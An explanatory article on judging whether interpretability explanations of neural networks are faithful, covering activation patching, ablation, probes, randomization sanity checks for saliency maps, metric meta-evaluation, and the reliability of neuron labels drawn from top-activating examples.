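# How to tell whether an interpretability explanation of a neural network is correct

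## What makes an explanation of a neural network correct

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior comes from numbers learned during training rather than rules that somebody wrote. Engineers choose the network's size, layout and training procedure, but not what it learns. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what a network has learned by studying its inside as well as its outputs. The field's roots go back decades, but the standards for judging its claims are still evolving, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Those standards matter because an explanation can convince nearly everyone who reads it and still be false.

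A network's weights are the numbers that are set during training. The network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes another list to the next layer. Many layers consist of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. In one common design, it outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, if the weights are 3 and −4, inputs of 2 and 1 give a total of 2, so the neuron outputs 2. Inputs of 1 and 2 give a total of −5, so it outputs zero. This output is the neuron's activation on that input. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers that a layer holds. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

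A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Layers of neurons update each token's list separately, and attention heads carry information between tokens. A head computes how much to draw on each earlier token, then adds a mixture of information from those tokens to the current token's list. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

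### What an explanation looks like

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behavior in terms that humans can understand. Explanations take different forms. A heat map colors the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most, such as the ears in a photograph of a cat. A neuron label is a short phrase such as "responds to curves." A circuit is a subset of the network's components, with an account of how they carry out a task together. An explanation can also be a sentence in ordinary English about what an activation represents or why the model gave its answer.

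All of these explanations rest on a claim about what the network, or a part of it, computes or responds to, and that claim can be right or wrong. The claim is easy to miss in a heat map, which looks like a measurement. Coloring the cat's ears implies that the ears did more than the rest of the picture to produce the output "cat", which may be false.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

The standard distinction between plausible and faithful explanations comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be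 the worst combination, because the judge has good reason to act on it and can't tell that it misrepresents the model's reasoning.

An explanation can help people without being correct. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that draws heat maps over text, highlighting random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the first kind of map more sensible and trust the model more when they see one, so they make better decisions, even though all the heat maps are false as explanations of the model.

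A strange-looking explanation can also be faithful, because the model may have learned something strange. Inspection alone can't show whether the strangeness comes from the model or the explanation. Yet for a long time researchers relied heavily on inspection. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that seemed reasonable. The survey ends in 2020, so this figure may not reflect current practice.

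Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simple enough to read leaves out some of what the network does, so the two will differ on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think that no method is likely to achieve strict faithfulness, and that the better goal is to identify the tasks and inputs for which an explanation is faithful enough to use.

### How a false story comes to fit

A researcher might label a neuron by collecting the sentences that activate it most, noticing that many mention sport, and writing down "sport". If they then print the five clearest examples as evidence, they are supporting the label with the same examples that suggested it, and they have run no test that the label could have failed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that visual inspection invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and can work like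 a Rorschach test, in which researchers find what they already expected.

The more neurons someone examines, the more likely it is that some will look meaningful by chance. If a neuron with no particular meaning has a one in twenty chance of producing a tidy-looking set of examples, someone who browses 200 such neurons will find about ten of these sets, and those ten are the ones that end up in the paper. Even a real pattern in the examples may come from the dataset rather than the neuron. This happened with neuron 221 of the language model BERT, where the examples that activated it most strongly suggested different concepts in different datasets.

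*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which more data of the same kind would not help. A translation model's training texts contain male doctors, but no female doctors and no other men. One of the model's neurons makes it choose the masculine Spanish article "el". The neuron could detect doctors or it could detect men, and both explanations fit every sentence in the training texts. Only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. This is a failure of identifiability, which means that the evidence does not determine which explanation is correct. Telling them apart would require a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

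Selecting examples is acceptable if readers know about it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) is a study by the AI company Anthropic of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a substitute for the model out of 30 million "features", units that are inactive on most inputs and often respond to one recognizable concept. For each prompt, they then drew a diagram of which features influenced which others. They report that the diagrams gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", a figure they call hard to quantify precisely. They say the published examples are success cases and call them a "biased sample".

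In one successful example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. If this is right, replacing the Texas features with California ones in the original model should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did when the researchers tried it. The diagram also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step path was not the whole mechanism.

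Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature labels before measuring the effects of such changes, and tried to run these checks only after choosing which cases to study, so a case should not have been included just because it passed. However, they did not formally register their hypotheses in advance or make a blinded comparison. They also acknowledge that their experimental setup forced some of the changes they measured inside the network to agree with the diagram, so they put most weight on the model's output. The Sacramento result is good evidence of a Texas step on that prompt, but it doesn't show how often the model works this way, because "satisfying" is the researchers' own judgment and about three prompts in four did not meet that standard.

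### Ablation, patching, probes and null models

Exchanging Texas for California is an intervention, meaning that the researcher changes something inside the network or in its input and measures the effect on the output. The simplest kind is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. For example, a researcher could zero an attention head and see whether the model still completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If it doesn't, the head matters for something, but the result doesn't show what. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that the activations on this prompt also carry the information that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a place. Losing any of this information could spoil the answer.

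Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation on one input with the activation recorded on another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the researcher runs the model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and saves its activations, then runs it on a matching sentence about the Colosseum, and the model answers "Rome". The researcher then reruns the Colosseum sentence but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. The model now answers "Paris", so that activation carries enough of the difference between the two landmarks to change the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the choice of source sentence determines what the experiment tests. For example, patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model stores the language, and might not affect its recall of the city.

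The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from a run with the behavior into a run without it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the activation is necessary. If a behavior needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone will not bring the behavior back, and a researcher who tries only this will wrongly dismiss A. If either component is enough on its own, breaking A alone will not remove the behavior, and a researcher who tries only that will make the same mistake.

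A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. They might record a model's activations on several thousand sentences, half in the past tense and half in the present, and train the probe to tell them apart. If it gets 95% of new sentences right, the activations contain information about tense. Probing involves no intervention on the network, so it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes could recover linguistic properties well above chance from models that did not need them for their task, even when the property was distributed as random noise.

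The tense probe's 95% score also needs to be compared with the score the same method gets on a null model, a system that researchers know lacks the claimed mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the usual null model as the same network with random weights. If a tense probe scored 90% on the random network, most of the original success would not depend on what the trained network had learned.

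### From a story to a hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos show how to make a claim testable by rewriting one three times. They start with the claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function. A selective neuron is one that responds mainly to a particular kind of thing, such as curves. Nobody could refute this claim, because it is unclear what evidence would show that these neurons are not the foundation. A slightly better version predicts that researchers will find selective neurons. That prediction could fail, but finding the neurons would not show that they do anything, and some would turn up by chance. The next version is about cause and effect, and predicts that ablating selective neurons will lower the network's accuracy.

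Their strongest version is more detailed and includes a competing explanation, so the experiment can support one and count against the other. If individual curve neurons are necessary, ablating them should reduce accuracy on round objects in particular, and ablating more selective neurons should reduce it more. If the network instead spreads its information about curves over many neurons, removing the shared pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

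A claim should also state its scope before anyone tests it, because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, a patching result holds for the kind of prompts in the experiment and does not extend to behavior elsewhere. The test should use data that played no part in forming the claim. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis so that researchers cannot quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one that fits.

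Lee and colleagues propose similar criteria in different terms. They say claims about a network's insides should be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove them wrong, and reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism turns up again in new runs and on unfamiliar inputs. The claims should also be predictive. In the translation example, this means stating in advance what the neuron will do on a sentence about a woman doctor. The researchers rate four families of methods against these criteria, by judgment rather than measurement, and find that none clearly meets all three. Probing, for example, does best on reproducibility but gets only a "maybe" on the other two.

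In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten prominent interpretability papers. They found none with a falsifiability test and three with a partial analysis of how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Because they picked the papers by hand and only one person coded them, these counts don't estimate how common the problem is. Their conceptual point, which doesn't depend on the counts, is that an intervention can have a large, real effect through a different mechanism from the one in the explanation.

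A single experiment is unlikely to show that an explanation is correct. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes strong evidence for a circuit as a combination of results: patching restores the behavior, ablation removes it, the behavior survives when researchers substitute a simpler circuit, and the findings hold on held-out examples. It also recommends patching unrelated activations as a control, since an effect that appears wherever researchers patch is weak evidence for the circuit.

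### Who tests the test?

All of this assumes that the tests work, which is hard to check. In most of machine learning, researchers can compare an output with a known right answer, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that no such answer exists for faithfulness. People cannot supply one, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

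An explanation may score well on such a measure because it is true, because the test is easy to pass, or because the intervention pushed the network into a state that no ordinary input produces. To find out which, researchers have to evaluate the test itself, a step known as meta-evaluation. They can apply it to a null model, where it should find nothing, or to a network into which they have built a mechanism themselves. Even if the test works in these cases, researchers need a further argument for trusting it on a network whose mechanisms nobody designed.

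## Saliency maps: a test on random weights, and tests of that test

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image, with one importance value for each pixel. An image classifier computes a score for every class in its training data, such as "speedboat" or "junco" (a small bird). To make the simplest kind of saliency map, a researcher takes the highest-scoring class and colors each pixel according to the gradient of that class's score, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter while the rest stayed the same. If S(x) is the class score for an image x, the map is ∂S/∂x.

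The earlier neuron, with weights 3 and −4, outputs 2 on inputs of 2 and 1, and its gradient there is (3, −4). Raising the first input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.4. A map of absolute values shows that the second input has the larger effect, but only a map that keeps the signs shows that the two inputs change the output in opposite directions.

Researchers took such maps to show which parts of an image a network relied on, and hoped to use them to debug models and uncover bias. They developed many variants, partly because the gradient can miss pixels that matter. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that if the score has already leveled off near its maximum, a slight change to any pixel does almost nothing, so the gradient is close to zero even at the pixels that produced the high score. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging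 the gradients along a path from a blank image, usually a black one, to the real image. It then multiplies each average by the difference between the pixel's real and blank values. A simpler variant, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. On the neuron above, both methods give 6 and −4, which add up to the output of 2.

SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. GradCAM works with the network's last convolutional layer instead of individual pixels, so its maps are coarser. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values as it passes back through the network, which makes the picture cleaner. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together.

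### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. They made a map for an image using a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and made the map again for the same image. If the two maps match, they reasoned, the method can't be used to find out what the network learned.

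Their largest experiments used Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. They randomized it in 17 stages, starting next to the output and working down to the input. In a separate experiment, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others alone. They also tested smaller networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They compared maps using several scores, including rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. They computed it with and without the signs of the pixels' values. Another score, structural similarity (SSIM), compares two pictures patch by patch.

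The gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the researchers randomized the network's weights, but the guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps barely changed, however much of the network they randomized. In one example, guided backpropagation gave almost indistinguishable maps of a child's X-ray for a network trained to estimate bone age and one of the same design with random weights.

With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of the bird in one photograph remained visible through several stages of randomization, and the scores that ignored signs stayed high. The signed correlation, though, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The maps still highlighted much the same pixels, but whether a pixel counted for or against the class had become arbitrary.

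The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labeled 7. These networks reached more than 95% accuracy on their training images by memorizing them, and did no better than chance on new ones. Gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps also changed, but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the class. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst relying on visual inspection alone could conceivably mistake a memorizing network's integrated gradients maps for legitimate ones. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, those maps could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

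To explain why a map of a random network can look so sensible, Adebayo and colleagues worked through a tiny network that slides a 3-by-3 grid of weights across an image. At each position, the grid works like the neuron above, with nine pixels as inputs. The network's score is the sum of the outputs at all positions.

Nine positions of the grid cover each pixel, and each position multiplies it by a different weight. The gradient at that pixel is the sum of those weights, counting only the positions where the weighted total was positive. In a patch of clear sky, the totals at neighboring positions tend to be all positive or all negative, so every pixel gets the same value. At the edge of a wing, the pattern of positive and negative totals changes, and so does the gradient. The map therefore traces edges even when the nine weights are random.

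An edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, does this without any network. Many edges in a photograph belong to the main object, so the result is easy to mistake for an explanation. The same mechanism may account for the maps of deep networks, but Adebayo and colleagues offer this only as a possibility.

### Was the test fair?

An earlier workshop paper by members of the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had made a broader claim that also covered integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Taly, who had both helped to develop integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) that this result came from two choices in the analysis.

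Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. If integrated gradients starts from a black image, it gives those pixels a score of exactly zero for any network, so two maps of the same image automatically agree on most pixels. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries are set to zero. When they left out the black pixels, randomizing the output layer alone lowered the correlation between the trained and randomized networks' maps to about 0.4. The remaining correlation does not show that the method ignores the weights, because integrated gradients multiplies by pixel brightness, and two maps made by multiplying the same image by random numbers have an average correlation of 0.424.

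The other choice was to take absolute values, and when the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero. Sundararajan and Taly studied only one method on one dataset, and they stressed that they had not shown the maps to be trustworthy. The later *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports signed and unsigned results side by side, and its results agree with theirs about the signs. The remaining issue is how the maps are displayed, because a viewer of a map of absolute values will see a digit whether the weights are trained or random.

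Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. A correct map of the trained network highlights the digit in an MNIST image, but a map of a random network may highlight it too, because the image contains nothing else. If the maps match for this reason, the match is not evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs often show one centered object, so they may have the same problem.

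In terms of causal inference, the task is a confounder. It determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to compare the maps. Yona and Greenfeld therefore define the effect of training on the map of an image x as an average over tasks t:

effect(x) = Σ_t [map(x; trained on t) − map(x; random)] × Pr(t | x)

The original test corresponds to including only ordinary tasks in this sum. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which a correct map should look different from a random network's map. For one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. For another, they put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation now passed. Its maps of a random network covered both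 photographs, while its map of the trained network covered only the espresso.

The evidence consists of example maps that the researchers judged by eye, but they had built the task and knew which photograph mattered, so it is enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to training. The original observation still holds, though. On ordinary photographs, the method can give nearly the same picture for a trained network and a random one, and a user who has only that picture can't tell which network it came from.

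### Noise can win

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a conflict between the randomization test and an occlusion test. For the occlusion test, they took the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, replaced the 30 regions that a map ranked highest with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how far the network's score fell. A better map should produce a larger fall. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. On the randomization test, however, guided backpropagation and LRP had done worse than those three methods.

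Several of these researchers helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their main arguments are mathematical, though, and one of them is easy to check from the formula for the similarity of two patches A and B:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Suppose the means are equal, so the first factor is 1, both variances are 0.05, and C₂ is 0.0009. If the covariance is 0.04, the similarity is 0.0809/0.1009, or about 0.80. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the similarity is 0.0009/0.1009, or less than 0.01. A method that drew fresh random noise each time would get this low score and rank near the top. Gradient maps are noisy in networks of this type, so some of their success on the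 test may come from noise.

Binder and colleagues also argue that randomizing from the top down leaves much of the network's behavior intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should give that pixel zero in both cases. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. The researchers' theorem covers two equally large groups of activations with random weights, one group at least ten times as strong as the other. When the stronger group's contribution to the next neuron is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more.

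Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When the researchers randomized one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, the new class scores were still strongly related to the original ones. The LRP maps hardly changed, as they should if the network hardly changed.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's behavior should change its explanation, but they would use the test only as a yes-or-no check for an effect, not to rank methods by the size of the effect. This seems right. Their occlusion results are weaker evidence for preferring guided backpropagation, because blurring produces unusual images and, as they acknowledge, altering the image differently would give different scores. Blurring an object's outline might also lower the score even if the outline in the map came from the image alone.

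The test is therefore weaker grounds for rejecting a method than it first seemed. If a map stays the same, the method may be faulty, but a researcher still has to check whether the network's behavior changed and whether the images allowed for a different map. A map that changes is even weaker evidence in a method's favor, since noise changes too. Researchers still use it as support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomized the layers of an image classifier, found that its maps changed a lot, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really uses. The result is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it. No critic has shown that people can tell whether a map is correct by looking at it, and the warning against trying to do so remains the most secure result of the original study.

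### Why metrics disagree

Occlusion and randomization are two of many metrics for heat maps, and different metrics often rank the same methods differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the best method on one metric was often the worst on another. The benchmark LATEC, from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), ranks methods under several metrics for each criterion and measures how far those metrics agree. It covers 3D data as well as ordinary images.

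Metrics can disagree even when none of them is faulty. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares criteria that include sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency measures how far the output drops when the input contains only the features that the explanation picks out, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness measures how far it drops when the input lacks those features, so a large drop is good.

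A classifier might answer "cat" if it detects either ears or whiskers. For a picture that shows both, an explanation that names only the ears gets a perfect score on sufficiency, because the ears alone produce the answer. It gets the worst possible score on comprehensiveness, because the whiskers still produce the answer when the ears are removed. Patching an activation in and patching it out can give conflicting results for the same reason.

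*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications on the evaluation of explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. It reports that the field still has no consensus on which metrics are appropriate.

### MetaQuantus: testing the metrics

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, give an example in which two faithfulness metrics rank three explanation methods, and the plain gradient comes first on one and last on the other. Without a known right answer, nobody can say which metric is correct. Their framework, MetaQuantus, makes the weaker check of whether a metric behaves consistently. The metric's scores should stay the same after a change too small to alter the network's prediction, and should change after one large enough to alter it.

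The researchers first change either the image or the network. To change the image, they might add noise to each pixel, between −0.001 and 0.001 for a minor change or between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one. To change the network, they multiply its weights by random numbers, which stay close to 1 for a minor change and vary widely for a disruptive one. Then they make the maps again, score them with the metric, and repeat the whole procedure K times.

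Next they compare the scores before and after. Intra-consistency asks whether the scores as a whole have shifted:

IAC = (1/K) Σ_k d(q, q′_k)

Here q is the list of original scores, one per image, and q′_k is the list after the kth change. The function d gives the p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is low when the scores have moved systematically in one direction. IAC should be high after minor changes and low after disruptive ones, so the researchers use 1 − IAC for disruptive changes so that higher is better in both cases.

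Inter-consistency uses the scores of several explanation methods:

IEC = (1/(N × L)) Σ_i Σ_j U_ij

N is the number of images and L is the number of methods. After a minor change, U_ij is 1 if method j keeps its rank on image i, and 0 if it doesn't. For example, scores of 0.76, 0.86 and 0.66 give the ranks 2, 1 and 3. If the second score falls to 0.75, the ranks become 1, 2 and 3, so only the third method keeps its rank. After a disruptive change, U_ij is 1 if the method's score got worse. The overall score, meta-consistency (MC), is the average of the four results.

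Suppose a metric scores three methods on 100 images, for 300 entries, and the researchers make each kind of change twice. The minor changes give average p-values of 0.8 and 0.6, so IAC for minor changes is their mean, 0.70. The disruptive changes give 0.05 and 0.15, which average 0.10, so IAC for disruptive changes is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If 200 of the 300 ranks stay the same after the minor changes, IEC for minor changes is 0.67. If 250 of the 300 scores get worse after the disruptive changes, IEC for disruptive changes is 0.83. The overall score is (0.70 + 0.90 + 0.67 + 0.83)/4, or about 0.78.

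A metric probably can't reach a score of 1. If a minor change only alters the scores at random, the p-values will spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5, so even a well-behaved metric would score about 0.88. Most of the ImageNet results for this part of the score are close to 0.5.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on ImageNet and three smaller datasets. On ImageNet, two faithfulness metrics had the best and worst averages. Pixel-Flipping, which removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the network's score, averaged 0.698. Faithfulness Correlation, which checks whether a map's values match the effects of masking pixels, averaged 0.480. After minor changes to the image or the weights, Faithfulness Correlation kept about a third of its ranks (0.342 and 0.329, respectively). Because it ranked three methods, shuffling the ranks at random would also keep a third of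 them on average.

Other metrics were stable, but their scores seldom worsened after disruptive changes. Complexity, which measures how widely a map spreads importance over the pixels, kept every rank after minor changes. After disruptive changes, it gave a worse score in only 23% of cases when the images were changed and 12% when the weights were changed. For Pointing-Game, which checks whether the most important pixel lies on the object, the figures were 20% and 3%. The researchers suspect that almost any map passes this check when the object fills much of the picture.

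Passing both checks would not show that a metric measures correctness. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric need not be valid, and their results include an example. The weight-randomization test, one of the ten metrics, averaged 0.697, close to the highest score, even though random noise can do well on that test.

An even clearer case would be a metric that ignores the map and returns the network's probability for the class it originally predicted. Minor changes would barely affect this probability, while disruptive changes would lower it because the network would now prefer another class. The metric would score very well on MetaQuantus even though it contains no information about the explanation.

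*Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) proposes scoring each map, scoring it again with its ranking reversed, and subtracting the second score from the first. Reversing the ranking turns the values 0.1, −0.1, 9.0 and 4.0 into 4.0, 9.0, −0.1 and 0.1. A metric that ignores the map gives a difference of zero, so this comparison would expose it.

The method is meant to show whether a map is better than most alternatives, since the same raw score can be excellent for one image and ordinary for another. On a small dataset with ten features, the researchers scored all 3,628,800 possible rankings of the features. Ordering pairs of explanations by the difference agreed with the original metric for 85% of pairs. Comparison with random maps needed more than six maps to match that agreement.

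Subtracting the reversed map's score doesn't fix a metric that measures the wrong thing. If a metric scores maps on how well they outline the object, an edge detector's map will score high and its reverse low, so the difference will be large. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that existing metrics mostly give a rough idea of how methods compare, because nobody knows what the correct map is. Researchers can remove some of that uncertainty by building the task themselves, as Yona and Greenfeld did. But Hedström and colleagues point out that even then the network may not have used the features the task's designers intended.

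## Neuron labels drawn from the strongest examples

A neuron label is a much broader claim than a saliency map, because it covers every input the network might receive rather than just one. Yet researchers usually base the label on the ten or twenty inputs in a large collection that activate the neuron most, as in the earlier "sport" example.

This is a sensible way to get a first guess. But the researcher hasn't looked at inputs that activate the neuron less strongly, or at inputs about sport that don't activate it at all. The strongest examples may also depend on which collection of inputs the researcher used.

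### BERT neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues encountered this last problem while studying BERT, a language model from Google (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). BERT's final layer produces 768 numbers for a marker token at the start of each sentence, and they treated each number as a neuron's activation.

The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly followed a different pattern in each of three sets of text, although the network was the same. Among questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" looked like a good label. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and were about a football stadium, the Battle of Britain and a recording contract. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

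To see how common this was, the researchers used four collections of text totaling 624,712 sentences. Annotators read sets of ten sentences and marked any property that at least three of them shared. Some sets held the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, and others held sentences chosen at random. A third group held the top ten for a "random direction", a sum of all 768 activations with random weights. Two annotators read each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

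Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons (80%), but in only 4 of the 29 random sets (14%), so the patterns in the top examples were mostly real. But they were just as common for random directions, where both annotators found one in 27 of 33 sets (82%). Finding a pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a more meaningful unit than an arbitrary mixture of neurons. The patterns also depended on which collection the text came from, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. They studied the final layer closely, and a more informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem.

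Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the narrow range of English in each collection and to BERT's similar activations for similar sentences. The collections are so narrow that a simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which one a sentence came from. If one question about a song lyric scores very high on a neuron, other questions about song lyrics will probably score high too, whatever the neuron represents. The top ten may then be a cluster of similar sentences that happens to score highest in that collection, and a different cluster will score highest in another collection.

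A few odd sentences also contribute to the illusion. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora questions took 48% of the top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the researchers left out these unusual questions. Some of the illusion also came from the annotators, who differed a lot in how readily they saw patterns. One averaged 0.56 patterns per set and another averaged 1.6.

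BERT does seem to have some directions with a stable meaning, but the researchers found them by looking at the whole range of activations. They split each collection of sentences into five equal groups, ordered by how strongly the sentences activated a neuron, and counted how often each common word appeared in each group. For 1.9% of word-neuron pairs, the count steadily rose or fell across the groups in all four collections. Five counts in random order would show such a trend in one collection with probability 2/5!, or 1.7%. If the collections were independent, this would happen in all four for about one in 13 million pairs.

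### Precision and recall

A label can fail by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, because it covers many sentences that leave the unit inactive. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow, because it misses the sentences with "won't". Two numbers measure these failures:

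precision = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (inputs that fit the label)

recall = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) / (inputs that activate the neuron)

Broad labels tend to have low precision, and narrow ones tend to have low recall. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high. Some papers swap the two terms because they treat the neuron as a detector for the concept, rather than the label as a prediction about the neuron.

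Suppose a neuron activates on 10,000 sentences in some collection, and the 20 that activate it most strongly are all about sport, so a researcher labels it "sport". The collection contains 3,000 sentences about sport, and 600 of them activate the neuron. As a prediction of when the neuron activates, the label has a precision of 600/3,000, or 20%, and a recall of 600/10,000, or 6%. Its F1 is 2 × 0.20 × 0.06 / 0.26, or about 9%. Although all of the top 20 fit the label, the neuron does not activate on 2,400 of the sentences about sport, and it activates on 9,400 sentences about other things.

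Asking more people to read the same 20 sentences would not reveal this. They would all agree that the label fits, and the researcher could report 100% agreement. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies that pay members of the public to rate labels still typically show them only the inputs with the highest activations.

### Labels written and scored by GPT-4

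Reading examples by hand is also too slow for the number of neurons in a large network. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) instead used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to read the examples for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure in which researchers ran 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 XL and kept the 20 that activated a given neuron most. GPT-4 read some of these texts, with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short label. A second language model, the simulator, then received the label and some text and predicted the activation on each token without seeing the real values. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together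 perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Predicting activations is a useful test of a label because a vague or mistaken one should lead to bad predictions. But the result depends heavily on the choice of text. Most neurons activate rarely, so a random sample may contain almost no activations to predict. The researchers therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which used a mix of the neuron's strongest examples and random ones.

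They had a more demanding test too. It replaced the neuron's activations inside GPT-2 XL with the simulator's predictions and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. As a comparison, it replaced the activations with the neuron's average:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activation)

Suppose the predictions changed the output by 0.02 and the average changed it by 0.05. The score would then be 1 − 0.02/0.05, or 0.6. A score of 0 would mean that the label was no more useful than knowing the neuron's average. This test took a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also found that people preferred the labels with higher scores, but this is evidence only that the labels were plausible, not faithful.

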